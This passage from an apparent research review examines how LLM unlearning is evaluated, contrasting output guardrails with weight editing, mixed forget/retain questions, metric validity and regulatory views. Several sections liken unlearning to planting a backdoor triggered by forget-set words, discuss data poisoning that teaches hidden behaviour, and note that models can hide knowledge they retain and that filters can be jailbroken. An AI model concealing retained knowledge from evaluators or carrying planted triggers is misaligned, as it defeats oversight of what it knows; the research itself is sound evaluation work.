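On News, GUARD-IT meets all four criteria. Turani and colleagues state that the forgotten content stays in the parameters, and that anyone who has the weights or removes the stored vectors gets the original model back. A PrivLeak near zero therefore means only that the forget articles no longer stand out in the probabilities the system computes, which a developer can achieve without erasing anything.

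GUARD-IT succeeds where the output filter fails because it acts before the model computes its probabilities. Turani and colleagues isolated this effect on TOFU's 1% forget set by keeping the step that recognizes forget questions but replacing the change in activations with an instruction to refuse. On Llama-3.2-1B, forget quality was 0.003 with the instruction and 0.77 with GUARD-IT. They describe this as the line between guardrailing and effective unlearning. By Yoon and colleagues' definition, GUARD-IT is still an external filter.

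The near-perfect PrivLeak on News may also be partly due to the choice of α. With α at zero, the score would be −99.8, while a large enough α can make the forgotten text less probable than unseen text, so some value in between should give a PrivLeak of zero. On TOFU, α was large enough to overshoot on most of the membership tests that Turani and colleagues ran, so an attacker who reversed the test's rule could still identify forget examples better than chance. On Books, PrivLeak was −25.5, far outside the accepted range.

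GUARD-IT's 0.7 on forget knowledge is almost as far from the reference as the output filter's 0.3. *Nullify* (2026), which also steers activations without training, comes closer. On News it scores 27 on forget knowledge and 51 on retain knowledge, and its PrivLeak of −5.18 is just outside the accepted range. The paper describes PrivLeak as near zero only when a method removes as much of the target knowledge as retraining does, but the collapsed gradient-ascent model and GUARD-IT are both counterexamples.

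## Questions that mix forgotten and retained material

In the tests described so far, every question concerns either the forget set or the retain set. Real users may ask about both at once, or mention a forgotten subject while asking about something else. In their position paper, Thaker and colleagues tried such mixed questions on TOFU and WMDP. Methods that had scored well on separate questions, including weight-editing methods and a guardrail, failed on the mixed ones.

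### Two authors in one question

The first experiment joins a TOFU question about a forgotten author to one about a retained author. In one pair, the first question asks who was born in Astana, Kazakhstan, on 7 February 1952. The answer is Nikolai Abilov, who is in the forget set. The second question asks for the full name of an author born in Accra, Ghana, on 17 July 1953. The answer is Adwoa Ampomah, who is in the retain set.

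| System | Forgotten author | Retained author |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | Gives no name and invents a career in historical fiction | Correct |
| Preference optimization | Refuses | Refuses |
| ECO | Correct | Correct |

The model trained with preference optimization, which teaches it to prefer refusals, answered both parts with a single reply, "I'm not sure I can help with that." ECO, the guardrail that adds noise to any question its classifier flags, didn't flag this one, and the model revealed the forgotten name.

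Thaker and colleagues then used the 10% forget set to measure how well the retained half of a mixed prompt is still answered. They asked each retained question alone and again paired with a forgotten one, and used ROUGE-L to compare the responses with the correct answer. Preference optimization and ECO both scored high on the single questions and much lower on the pairs. Both usually treated the whole prompt as forgotten material, so ECO's leak in the example was not its typical failure.

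Gradient ascent scored about the same in both settings, but it scored lower than either of the other methods on single questions. Its stability is weak evidence in its favour because the experiment scored only the retained half of each answer. A model that also answered the forgotten half correctly would have appeared just as stable.

### A virus among the wrong answers

In the second experiment, Thaker and colleagues took harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU and changed only one randomly chosen wrong option in each, replacing it with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in WMDP's forget data. They left out 265 questions containing "EXCEPT" or "NOT", because "SARS-CoV-2" might have been a correct answer to them.

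After this change, Zephyr-7B with RMU lost nearly 30% on college biology and 28% on MMLU overall. These are probably percentage points, because a fall of 28 points from RMU's usual 57% would leave it close to chance, which is how the paper describes the result. The original model generally did better than before, presumably because the virus was easy to rule out. The questions had not become harder, so the loss must come from the unlearning.

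RMU's accuracy fell less on virology, where it was already near chance. Thaker and colleagues also tested a version of RMU with latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations during training to make the unlearning more robust. That version scored below chance in every category.

### Why separated questions reward sorting

Both experiments target a weakness in the design of the benchmarks. Let f be the original model, and let g be a check that gives 1 if a question seems to concern the forget set and 0 if not. A system that merely sorts questions then behaves as follows:

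$$f'(x)=\begin{cases}\text{refusal or noise} & \text{if } g(x)=1\\ f(x) & \text{if } g(x)=0\end{cases}$$

If g sorts the benchmark's questions correctly, the system withholds every forgotten answer and does no worse on the retained ones. The score is the same whether g is a separate program or a pattern in edited weights. But on a paired question, both values of g are wrong. If g is 1, the system withholds the retained answer, as with preference optimization. If g is 0, it reveals the forgotten one, as with ECO. The retrained reference doesn't need to sort questions, because it lacks only one of the two answers.

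This suggests a hypothesis about weight editing: some edited models may work like a built-in filter. They would still hold the knowledge, but would have learned to disrupt their own processing whenever a text resembles the forget set. RMU's training objective makes this plausible:

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha_f\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z^{f}-c\,u\rVert^2+\alpha_r\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z^{r}-z^{r}_{\text{orig}}\rVert^2$$

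Here z^f and z^r are the model's activations at one layer on forget and retain text, u is a fixed random direction, c sets the strength of the push, and the two α values weight the terms. The first term pushes activations on hazardous text towards a random vector, and the second keeps activations on all other text where they were in the original model. Neither term requires the later layers to lose anything they store.

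### BLUR

*BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) turned both experiments into a benchmark. Five of its six authors also wrote the position paper, so it extends that work but is not an independent replication.

BLUR puts forget and retain questions in the same prompt, using questions from TOFU, Who's Harry Potter, WMDP and RWKU, a benchmark about 200 famous people. One prompt follows a question about what Harry sees in the Mirror of Erised with one about a kingdom in a different fantasy series. For WMDP, Hu and colleagues rewrote biology and chemistry items as open-ended questions and paired them with college-level questions from seven subjects.

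The score is the share of the original model's answer to the retained question that reappears, in the same order, in the unlearned model's answer. The table gives this score for the retained question alone before the arrow and for the joined question after it. "KL" marks versions with an added term that keeps the model's predictions on retained data close to the original's.

| Method | TOFU | Harry Potter | WMDP | RWKU |
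|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.32 → 0.31 | 0.31 → 0.14 | 0.23 → 0.06 | 0.25 → 0.09 |
| Gradient ascent, KL | 0.59 → 0.38 | 0.30 → 0.15 | 0.29 → 0.08 | 0.26 → 0.09 |
| NPO | 0.52 → 0.30 | 0.30 → 0.15 | 0.19 → 0.06 | 0.19 → 0.05 |
| NPO, KL | 0.57 → 0.36 | 0.30 → 0.14 | 0.20 → 0.03 | 0.21 → 0.06 |
| SCRUB | 0.48 → 0.28 | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.33 → 0.10 | 0.33 → 0.11 |

Gradient ascent was again stable on TOFU, but it started from the lowest score of the five. Its answers to single TOFU questions had a perplexity above 100, compared with about 1.1 for the original model's. Its output was already so poor that adding a second question could make it little worse.

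The other drops look large partly because of the metric. Hu and colleagues gave no joined-question score for the original models. *RA²* (2026), a paper on a weight-editing method designed to protect knowledge close to the forget set, reports a score of only 0.24 for the original model on WMDP. Even with no unlearning, the model reproduces less than a quarter of its earlier answer when the prompt contains another question, probably because it words the answer differently or more briefly.

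RMU keeps 54% of that 0.24 and the *RA²* method keeps 70%, while the five methods in the table keep between 14% and 44%. Unlearning therefore makes joined questions harder to answer, but by less than it appears from the raw scores. Some of the remaining loss is general damage, since these models also scored low on single questions.

BLUR's version of the swapped-option test draws the inserted term from a list of frequent words in the forget data. RMU's accuracy on MMLU fell from 61.0% to 49.7%, a smaller drop than when the inserted term was SARS-CoV-2. Accuracy changed by less than two points for gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB, and most of them improved. Hu and colleagues suggest that these methods make the forget terms improbable, which helps the model reject the inserted option.

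Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, found the opposite for NPO. When they inserted the term SARS-CoV-2, accuracy fell by an average of 23% relative to the original Zephyr-7B for RMU and two variants, and by 43% for six preference-based methods, including two versions of NPO. The choice of term and the training settings may explain the conflict. RMU's weakness is better established because it appeared in all three studies.

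### Which question comes first

These experiments did not score the forgotten half of a joined question. Jeung, Yoon and No (2025), in *SEPS*, scored both halves, with the questions in either order. Let R be the average score on the retained questions and F the average on the forgotten ones. Their separability score is

$$\mathrm{SEPS}=\max(R-F,\,0)$$

A score of 1 means the model answers every retained question and none of the forgotten ones. A score of 0 means it reveals at least as much about the forgotten material as about the retained. Even the retrained reference would probably score below 1, given the word overlap seen on TOFU.

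The table shows results for TOFU's 1% forget set. The first two columns cover questions asked alone, and higher is better in all three columns. The first four methods also train on retained data.

| Method | Retained ability | Forgetting | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| NPO | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Maximizing entropy | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Training on refusals | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
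| IDK+AP | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| MP-IDK | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.55 |

Maximizing entropy trains the model to assign equal probability to every possible next token on forget text. It had the best forgetting score on single questions but almost no separability. With entropy maximization, gradient ascent and NPO, adding a single forget question lowered the score on the retained question to about the level of a forget question asked alone. A filter that classifies the prompt as a whole would produce the same pattern.

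Models trained to refuse failed in another way. They tended to answer the first question and refuse the second, regardless of which one concerned forgotten material. They often refused the second of two questions about retained material, and they revealed the answer to the first of two questions about forgotten material more often than when it was asked alone. A filter that sorted text by subject would do neither. These models seem to have learned partly from the format of their training data, in which each prompt contained one question.

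Jeung and colleagues propose MP-IDK, which trains on prompts that contain one question about forgotten material and one about retained material, in both orders. Its separability fell from 0.55 on the smallest forget set to 0.46 on the 5% set and 0.26 on the 10% set. The method still teaches the model to reply "I don't know", so the improvement shows more precise suppression and is not evidence of removal.

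### Evidence on the built-in filter

The best support for the built-in filter hypothesis comes from work on RMU. Dang and colleagues compare unlearning to planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger word sets off, with words from the forget set as the triggers. If so, a stronger push during training should make a stray trigger more harmful, and accuracy on the swapped questions did tend to fall as the strength c rose. When they added random noise to the activations for retained text during training, RMU recovered about a third of its lost accuracy and its two variants more than 80%, with little change in ordinary WMDP and MMLU scores.

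Dang and colleagues conclude that unlearning hides knowledge instead of erasing it. Their experiments show that forget words trigger disruption, but not what knowledge remains in the model. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) addresses that question more directly. It reports that replacing some of an edited model's internal states largely restored its output about the forgotten material, which is consistent with unlearning changing how the model retrieves knowledge while leaving the knowledge stored.

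BLUR adds a relearning test, in which Hu and colleagues briefly trained unlearned models further on text that did not contain the answers. For the model unlearned with NPO on WMDP, overlap with the original model's answers to forget questions rose from 0.08 to 0.26 after training on closely related text. It rose to 0.15 after training on Lorem Ipsum, placeholder text that cannot have taught the model any biology. But the NPO model had been writing near-gibberish, so regained fluency may explain part of the increase. On RWKU, training on Lorem Ipsum lowered the scores of all three methods tested.

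Other results fit the hypothesis poorly, because a clean filter would not affect unrelated abilities. In an arithmetic experiment in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), an RMU setting that cut accuracy on the forget task from 87% to 4% also cut accuracy on the retained task from 88% to 52%. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compares models that differ in how much internal structure the forgotten and retained subjects share. At the same level of forgetting, the models with the most shared structure lost roughly four times as much retained ability as those with the least, under both RMU and a form of gradient ascent. That suggests damage to shared knowledge, although a built-in filter might also fail to distinguish two subjects that the model represents in similar ways.

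The answer may differ by method. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) examines how strongly each fact is connected to others in the model. Before unlearning, better-connected facts were easier to recall, with average correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter method, the correlations were weaker but still positive, as one would expect if the method overrides answers but leaves the underlying connections intact. After gradient ascent with a KL term, the correlations were negative in all eight combinations of model and subject, meaning that better-connected facts had become harder to recall than others. A built-in filter is therefore a reasonable hypothesis for RMU and the Harry Potter method, but less convincing for gradient ascent.

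### Overlap that splitting cannot remove

A guardrail could handle many joined questions by splitting the prompt and checking each part. Hu and colleagues also wrote 50 questions that are hard to split, such as one asking how the One Ring and Harry Potter's Elder Wand reflect the corrupting influence of power. They gave these to models that had unlearned only Harry Potter, and a language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. Most answers got the top grade for withholding Harry Potter material, but more than 80% scored below 3 for correct information about *The Lord of the Rings*. The gradient-ascent model repeated the question. The ideal answer is unclear, because a model that had never learned about the wand might invent something about it.

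*DUSK* (2025) tests knowledge that appears in both forget and retain documents. A model retrained without the forget documents would still have this knowledge, but a filter that blocked everything in the forget documents would withhold it.

*ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) instead pairs harmful and benign uses of the same concept. Its 2,583 pairs cover subjects such as cybersecurity and disinformation. A model's score is its helpfulness on the benign questions minus its harmfulness on the harmful ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, RMU scored 0.31, the best of four weight-editing methods, while a model trained only on the benign material scored 0.62. Kale and Harris caution that GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful answers and GPT-5 wrote the benign ones, so a model might tell them apart by style.

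None of these later benchmarks tested a guardrail, so ECO is the only guardrail with results on joined questions. The closest later evidence is on how accurately guardrails flag ordinary questions. *CURaTE* (2026), which proposes a guardrail for successive deletion requests, compares its classifier with GUARD's on TOFU and two other benchmarks. GUARD's classifier caught about 95% of forget questions, but only about 30% of its flags were correct. Deng and colleagues had reported no errors on TOFU's original questions. False alarms do relatively little harm with GUARD because it blocks only the words of the stored answer. For the same reason, it might still answer the retained half of a joined question. More than 90% of *CURaTE*'s flags were correct, but it blocks the whole response, so even a correct flag on a joined question would withhold the retained answer.

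## What a filter's high score shows about a metric, and what it does not

Guardrails matched weight editing on some benchmark scores and fell well short on others. Where they matched it, the results support a short argument about the metric:

1. A guardrail leaves the model's weights unchanged, so any influence the forget set had on them is still there.
2. On the metric in question, the model with the guardrail scores as well as a model with edited weights.
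3. A system can therefore reach that score without any removal.
4. So the score alone is not sufficient evidence that the edited model has lost the forget set's influence.

The argument assumes that the forget set influenced the weights to begin with. This is certain for TOFU and MUSE-News, whose designers trained the models on the forget sets, and hardly in doubt for GPT-4 and Harry Potter. Only experiments can show whether a guardrail matches an edited model, and the conclusion holds only for scores that a guardrail can reach. Thaker and colleagues' two-step filter lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP biology to 47.5%, so a model can reach that score without having any knowledge removed. The filter could not reach RMU's 31.2%, so the argument did not extend to RMU's score until later guardrails, such as ECO, lowered accuracy to chance.

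One successful guardrail is enough to show that a metric can be satisfied without changing the model's weights, but a failure shows much less because a better guardrail may still pass. For example, an output filter fails on PrivLeak, while GUARD-IT, which also leaves the weights unchanged, scores close to the ideal of zero on MUSE-News.

### Four systems that an output metric sorts into two groups

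Removal and suppression can each occur without the other. An output metric uses only a system's answers, so it can detect whether those answers reveal the forgotten material, but it cannot directly detect whether the material still influences the weights.

| System | Influence removed? | Silent? | Output metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU's retrained reference | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| Original model behind an effective filter | No | Yes | Pass |
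| Image model trained without copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse | Yes | No | Fail |
| Original model | No | No | Fail |

Bogen and colleagues describe a real image model, CommonCanvas, trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. These included personal photographs of Mickey Mouse, but no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of him. CommonCanvas can still produce a recognizable Mickey. An output metric would count this as a failure to forget the copyrighted pictures, although they were never in the training data. A good score is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for removal.

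Comparing a system with the retrained reference resolves some of these cases. CommonCanvas would pass because it was itself trained without the pictures. A filter that refuses would fail wherever the reference outputs a made-up answer. But a guardrail can imitate those made-up answers, as GUARD did on TOFU's smallest forget set.

### Conclusions that do not follow

A filter's high score does not mean that the edited model failed to remove the knowledge, because two systems can get the same score for different reasons. In natural language inference, a model that reads both sentences may be reasoning correctly even though a hypothesis-only model often guesses the right label. Likewise, an edited model with a good forgetting score may have lost all of the forget set's influence, some of it or none. Xu and colleagues hold that neither a refusal nor a change in the parameters establishes removal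 by itself.

Nor is the metric useless. If an edited model still gives an invented author's correct birthplace, it has not forgotten it, so a bad score can be strong evidence. A good score can also be evidence of removal, but its strength depends on how often models that keep the knowledge score well too. If s stands for a good score, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{removed}\mid s)}{P(\text{not removed}\mid s)}=\frac{P(s\mid\text{removed})}{P(s\mid\text{not removed})}\times\frac{P(\text{removed})}{P(\text{not removed})}$$

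How strongly a good score supports removal depends on how often edited models that keep the knowledge also score well. Suppose, as an invented example, that one in four edited models has lost the knowledge and that 90% of those score well. If 60% of the other models also score well, a good score raises the probability of removal only from 25% to 33%. If just 5% of them do, the probability rises to 86%. The guardrail experiments show that a system can keep the knowledge and score well, but they do not show how often edited models do so, because guardrails are not a sample of edited models.

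Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, a shared software framework for unlearning research, trained 30 models on the facts in TOFU's 10% forget set and 30 on similar material without those facts. They checked how well various metrics separated the two groups. ROUGE, a simple output score, had an AUC of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, so it clearly carries some information about what a model knows. But the models in this test had either learned the facts or not, and a model trained to hide what it knows would be harder to recognize.

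A high score also does not show that filters are adequate protection, because it covers only the questions in the benchmark, and the same filter can fail on other questions. One trained classifier refused every English TOFU question about a forgotten author, but only 7% of the questions in the largest forget set when they were in Chinese. Thaker and colleagues say they do not claim that prompting or filtering is a universal solution.

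### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem in studying things nobody can measure directly, such as personality. They call these things constructs, and a test has construct validity if its scores are good evidence about the construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies this idea to the capabilities of language models. It describes two criteria as the core of Cronbach and Meehl's original 1955 formulation of construct validity. Convergent validity means that different measures of the same construct agree. Discriminant validity means that a measure does not also respond to some other construct.

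Nobody can tell from a model's weights whether a document still influences them, so removal is a construct that must be measured indirectly. An ideal filter suppresses all of the targeted information in the output but removes none of it from the weights. If that filter gets a top score on a metric, the metric is responding to suppression and lacks discriminant validity as a measure of removal.

On MUSE, the idealized output filter scores close to the best possible value on verbatim memorization and close to the worst on PrivLeak. The two scores would not disagree so completely if both measured removal. The metrics were designed to measure different things, so the disagreement is not a defect in the benchmark, but it is a reason not to treat either score as a measure of removal.

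However, a filter is only one specially built system, and psychologists usually assess discriminant validity from correlations across many cases. Among weight-editing methods, those that suppress more knowledge might still tend to remove more of it. A metric could then rank those methods fairly well even though it scores every filter wrongly.

Weak evidence of validity is common across language-model benchmarks. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers presented any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. Most papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as the definition of unlearning is.

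Two recommendations from Bean and colleagues fit unlearning closely. The first is that benchmark designers measure "the phenomenon and only the phenomenon", for example by testing how well a system can score with a secondary skill alone. A guardrail baseline does this for suppression. The second is that when a term has no agreed definition, researchers say what it excludes. Their example is that repeating memorized answers is not reasoning. Designers of a removal benchmark could likewise specify that withholding an answer is not removal.

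A metric's validity depends on the claim its score is used to support. A metric that cannot distinguish a filter from a retrained model may still be a good measure of what users can get out of a system.

### Objections to the comparison itself

Some guardrails did well because their designers had looked at the test. The keyword match relies on the author names in TOFU's questions and answers, and ECO's first WMDP classifier relied on the word "college". In their position paper, Thaker and colleagues acknowledge that designing an effective filter can require inspecting the test questions, but they do not want to forbid this because that would rule out methods that work well in practice.

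This objection does not refute the validity argument, because even a system fitted to the test shows that passing does not require removal. But it does affect the diagnosis of what is wrong with the benchmark. A keyword match may pass because the benchmark's questions are too uniform, in which case more varied questions would expose it. The hypothetical filter in Deng and colleagues' experiments is assumed to catch every leak, however the question is worded. When that filter passes, better questions cannot fix the problem, because the metric itself does not distinguish suppression from removal.

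Weight-editing methods, like filters, can be fitted to the test questions. PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests, has a separate test set, but Thaker and colleagues found papers that claimed successful unlearning on the same questions used for training.

Another objection is that the models were unequal. On Harry Potter, for example, GPT-4 with an instruction beat a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B. This undermines any ranking of the methods but not the validity argument, which requires only that a system that knows the books still scores well. Other comparisons, such as those on Zephyr-7B, used the same model. The inequality also sometimes favoured fine-tuning. Thaker and colleagues used a generic instruction, and they suggest that one tailored to each model might have been fairer and performed better.

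The assumption that users are honest and ask only ordinary questions is harder to dismiss. Most unlearning benchmarks also use such questions, so the assumption applies equally to guardrails and edited models tested on them. Thaker and colleagues add that fine-tuning is also brittle, and that nobody had conclusively shown it to be more robust than prompting or filtering. Some work suggested that filters are harder to jailbreak, but other researchers had found inputs that defeat them.

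This is a sound defence of the comparison but a weaker defence of using filters in practice, where nobody can ensure that users are honest. Thaker and colleagues concede in the position paper that restricting access to the weights may be more realistic than restricting what people ask.

### Whether withholding the answer is enough

Users who can reach a model only through an interface see only its answers. Thaker and colleagues argue that in this case a filter protects the forgotten data as well as fine-tuning does, as long as both produce the same answers. They see guardrails as a possible first line of defence, or as a temporary measure until the developer can fine-tune the model.

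One argument for treating interface access as the relevant case for privacy is that once a developer has published the weights, anyone may have kept a copy, and no later unlearning can take the data back. Unlearning for privacy would therefore make sense only if the developer never released the model that learned the data. But this leaves out a developer who unlearns the data first and publishes the weights afterwards. That developer would need to remove the data from the weights, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter.

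Yoon and colleagues discuss the same position under the heading "Isn't It Enough to Not Answer?" They agree that withholding an answer is valuable, and often sufficient when the only goal is to control outputs. They consider it insufficient when the goal is to remove the data's influence, or when the forgetting must survive later changes to the model. They give two reasons. First, withholding answers on a fixed set of prompts shows only that the system controls its output on those prompts, and rewording, translation or a little further training may bring the information back. Second, training data can teach a model skills that it can use without reproducing any of that data.

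The two groups disagree less than their different emphases suggest. Both accept suppression as a way to control what users see, and Thaker and colleagues do not claim that a guardrail meets the formal definition of unlearning. In practice, whether suppression is enough depends on what the person asking for deletion is entitled to.

Bogen and colleagues point out that if the complaint is that a company used someone's data without consent, suppressing outputs may be beside the point. It may not even matter that the model can still infer things about that person, provided it does so from data the company was allowed to use. They add that if the complaint is about exposure, removing the data may not help. A model retrained without someone's records may still correctly infer that person's health status from what it learned about similar people, if a user supplies the person's address and demographic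 details. Only some control over outputs would prevent this.

Bogen and colleagues cite a 2019 judgment in which the Court of Justice of the European Union required Google to remove certain links from search results shown in the relevant countries, but not necessarily to delete the information from its underlying storage. A search index differs from a trained model, but the judgment is a precedent for treating suppression as a sufficient remedy.

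The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, is more sceptical about filters for generative AI than CNIL, which recommends them as a fallback when retraining would be disproportionate. *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*, part of the ICO's *Response to the consultation series on generative AI* (2024), covers 28 responses from organizations to a public consultation. Developers and industry groups mostly argued that retraining was impractical and that output filters should handle erasure requests. Civil society groups doubted that filters would withstand jailbreaks and wanted developers to retrain noncompliant models. The ICO replied that filters "may not be sufficient" because they don't remove the data from the model. It told organizations to have a way of meeting requests that covers the trained model itself if the model contains personal data.

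### Deletion requests that accumulate

Even where suppression would be enough, a guardrail has to keep working as the number of unlearning requests grows. Dorna and colleagues object that prompting methods, which detect sensitive questions and obscure the answers, are "not practically scalable". They do not test this claim, but it is plausible for a filter that reads a list of names with every question. At roughly five tokens per name, a list of 10,000 names would add 50,000 tokens to each check.

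Thaker and colleagues concede that guardrails may become slower and less accurate as the list of unlearning requests grows. They point to the prompted Llama-2-7B filter's errors on TOFU, but TOFU's largest forget set has only 20 authors, so these results are weak evidence of how guardrails would perform with thousands of requests.

Other guardrails avoid the long prompt but have different problems with long lists. A keyword match can search a large list with little compute, but it would block harmless questions about anyone who shares a name with a forgotten person. ICCU needed only about a dozen groups to cover WMDP's biology questions, though broad groups can catch questions that only resemble the forgotten ones.

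Weight editing does not clearly scale better than guardrails. On MUSE, gradient ascent and NPO lost utility over four successive unlearning requests, and in Pan and Wang's experiment, RMU reduced Llama-3-8B to chance on MMLU after three rounds. The scaling objection is a reason to doubt guardrails as a long-term solution, but not a reason to prefer the edited models in these studies. It also doesn't affect the validity argument, because a filter that works for 20 authors is enough to show what a metric misses.

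### Skills that outlast the forgotten examples

Yoon and colleagues use the term "derived capability" for a competence that a model plausibly owes to the forget set and that extends beyond the examples in it. In their main example, which is hypothetical, a company trains its model on step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems from another developer's model, which that developer's terms prohibit. The company's model becomes better at mathematics, and the developer later demands that the company make it unlearn the solutions.

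The company could put a filter in front of the model to refuse every problem in the stolen dataset. The filtered model would get a perfect forgetting score on a benchmark made up of those problems. But the company would still benefit from the data, because the model would solve other problems better than it could have without the stolen solutions.

Suppose a model trained on the solutions solves 60% of a set of new problems, and a model retrained without those solutions solves 40%. By Yoon and colleagues' definition, successful unlearning should bring the first model's score down to about 40%, but the filter leaves it at 60%. Refusing all mathematics would lower the score too far, since the retrained model can still solve 40% of the problems.

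The usual division into forget and retain scores makes this problem worse. A benchmark would probably treat general mathematical ability as something to preserve, so a method that kept the score at 60% would get the full utility score. Yoon and colleagues argue that a method designed to preserve such a skill may be useful, but it is not unlearning. The retrained reference therefore has to determine what counts as utility.

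Yoon and colleagues also discuss data poisoning, in which an attacker plants training examples that teach the model a hidden behaviour, such as misclassifying any text that contains a certain trigger. Checking whether the model can still recite the planted examples would miss the damage, because the attacker never aimed to have them reproduced. In a 2025 study they cite, which used only poisoned examples as the forget set, existing unlearning methods often failed to remove the planted behaviour across several types of attack and model.

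Derived capabilities matter more for some forget sets than for others. A model that learns where an invented novelist was born probably learns little else from that fact, so a filter that blocks it hides most of what there was to forget. But training on thousands of worked solutions or a large collection of code could affect almost anything the model does. It is also hard to tell how much of a general skill came from the disputed data unless there is a reference model retrained without it.

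### The cost of retraining and the name "unlearning"

Yoon and colleagues defend a definition of unlearning based on retraining against the objection that nobody can afford to retrain the largest models. They argue that a goal can be well defined even when it is hard to reach, and that replacing it with an easier one hides what a method guarantees. They do not ask every researcher to retrain such a model. Researchers without a retrained model to compare against can justify a substitute, or say that their method has a different goal, such as withholding answers.

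This settles what a paper may claim, but a developer who receives a deletion request for a very large model still has no direct way to check that it has complied. The retrained reference also depends on a decision about which training data to leave out. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to forget Spiderman should cover photographs of people in Halloween costumes. An unlearned model might match the reference produced by one choice but not another.

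Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for cases where someone can specify the forget set exactly. Many requests are too vague for that. "Forget Stephen King" could refer to his biography, his novels, quotations from them or discussion of the film adaptations. A model told to forget that Paris is the capital of France might also have to avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital. Yoon and colleagues regard such choices as policy questions that can't be settled from the training data.

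Thaker and colleagues had made a similar proposal in their 2024 position paper. They recommended using "unlearning" only for removing the influence of specific training data, and "censorship" or "alignment" for blocking a general topic or information that may never have been in the data. Bogen and colleagues include suppression in their working definition because researchers now use the word that way, but they say that methods for suppressing outputs arguably have nothing to do with unlearning.

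How to read a filter's score depends on what the benchmark is taken to test. Yoon and colleagues class WMDP as a test of whether developers can suppress a capability, since it has no defined forget set. On that reading, a filter that lowers accuracy to chance without harming other abilities has passed the test. Its result counts only against the further inference by Li and colleagues that a model with a low score probably lacks the hazardous knowledge.

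Researchers could also keep "unlearning" as a general term and add a qualifier, such as "data unlearning" or "behaviour unlearning". Yoon and colleagues call this a reasonable compromise if each qualifier commits a paper to a particular kind of evidence. They note that some papers present their goal as deleting training data but measure success mainly by how close ROUGE on the forget questions gets to zero. A more precise name would not help such papers unless they also changed their evidence.

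## Tests that look past the answers

Because removing knowledge and suppressing it can produce the same answers, researchers have also tested metrics on models whose training data they know, compared activations inside models, and trained unlearned models further to see whether the knowledge comes back. The main studies did not include a guardrail, but their methods are clear enough to work out how a filtered model would score. That score often depends on whether the tester examines the whole system or only the model inside the filter.

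### Sixty models with a known history

To test the metrics, Dorna and colleagues trained 60 versions of Llama-3.2-1B, half with the facts in TOFU's largest forget set and half without. In the first group, some models learned the facts from the original answers, and others from reworded answers or long biographies. In the second group, some models trained on similar material, such as false answers to the same questions or biographies of real celebrities. A metric that only detects familiarity with the style of TOFU's answers would therefore not reliably separate the two groups.

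Faithfulness is how well a metric m tells the groups apart:

$$\mathrm{Faithfulness}=\mathrm{AUC}\big(m(P),\,m(N)\big)$$

The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen model from P, the group that learned the facts, scores higher than a randomly chosen model from N, the group that did not.

Robustness is about whether a good result lasts. Dorna and colleagues took roughly 400 models unlearned with eight weight-editing methods. For each metric, they kept the models that had forgotten according to that metric and retained at least 80% of their utility. They then changed these models in two ways. Quantization stores the weights as less precise 4-bit numbers. This cannot add knowledge, so a rise in the score suggests that the metric failed to detect knowledge the model still had. Relearning fine-tunes the model for one pass over the forget set. This teaches the facts again, so they checked whether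 the unlearned model learned them faster than the retrained reference did.

$$Q=\min\!\left(\frac{m_{\text{unl}}}{m'_{\text{unl}}},\,1\right)\qquad R=\min\!\left(\frac{m'_{\text{ret}}-m_{\text{ret}}}{m'_{\text{unl}}-m_{\text{unl}}},\,1\right)$$

Here m is the score before the change and m′ is the score after it, for the unlearned model (unl) and the retrained reference (ret). The formula for Q follows *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) because the original version seems to reverse the two scores.

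The table shows some of the results. All three scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Probability of a reworded answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Min-K% membership test | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

Extraction strength was the best metric overall. It measures how little of an answer a tester has to supply before the model completes the rest word for word. If a model needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer, its extraction strength is 0.75. The truth ratio separated the two groups slightly better, but many models that had forgotten the facts by this measure relearned them suspiciously fast.

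Membership tests separated the groups almost as well as the truth ratio did, but quantization alone often reversed their results. This is a reason to be cautious about PrivLeak, which uses the Min-K% membership test.

### Where a filter would land

None of these groups included a guardrail. The 60 models answered freely, and all the unlearned ones had edited weights. The study therefore does not repeat the guardrail test.

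If half of the models that learned the facts were behind a perfect output filter, those systems would have an extraction strength of zero, because a refusal reproduces no part of the correct answer. That is lower than the score of almost every model that never learned the facts. The metric's faithfulness would fall from 0.92 to about 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, and ROUGE's would fall to about 0.40. If the tester bypassed the filter and ran the metrics on the models inside, both would keep their original faithfulness.

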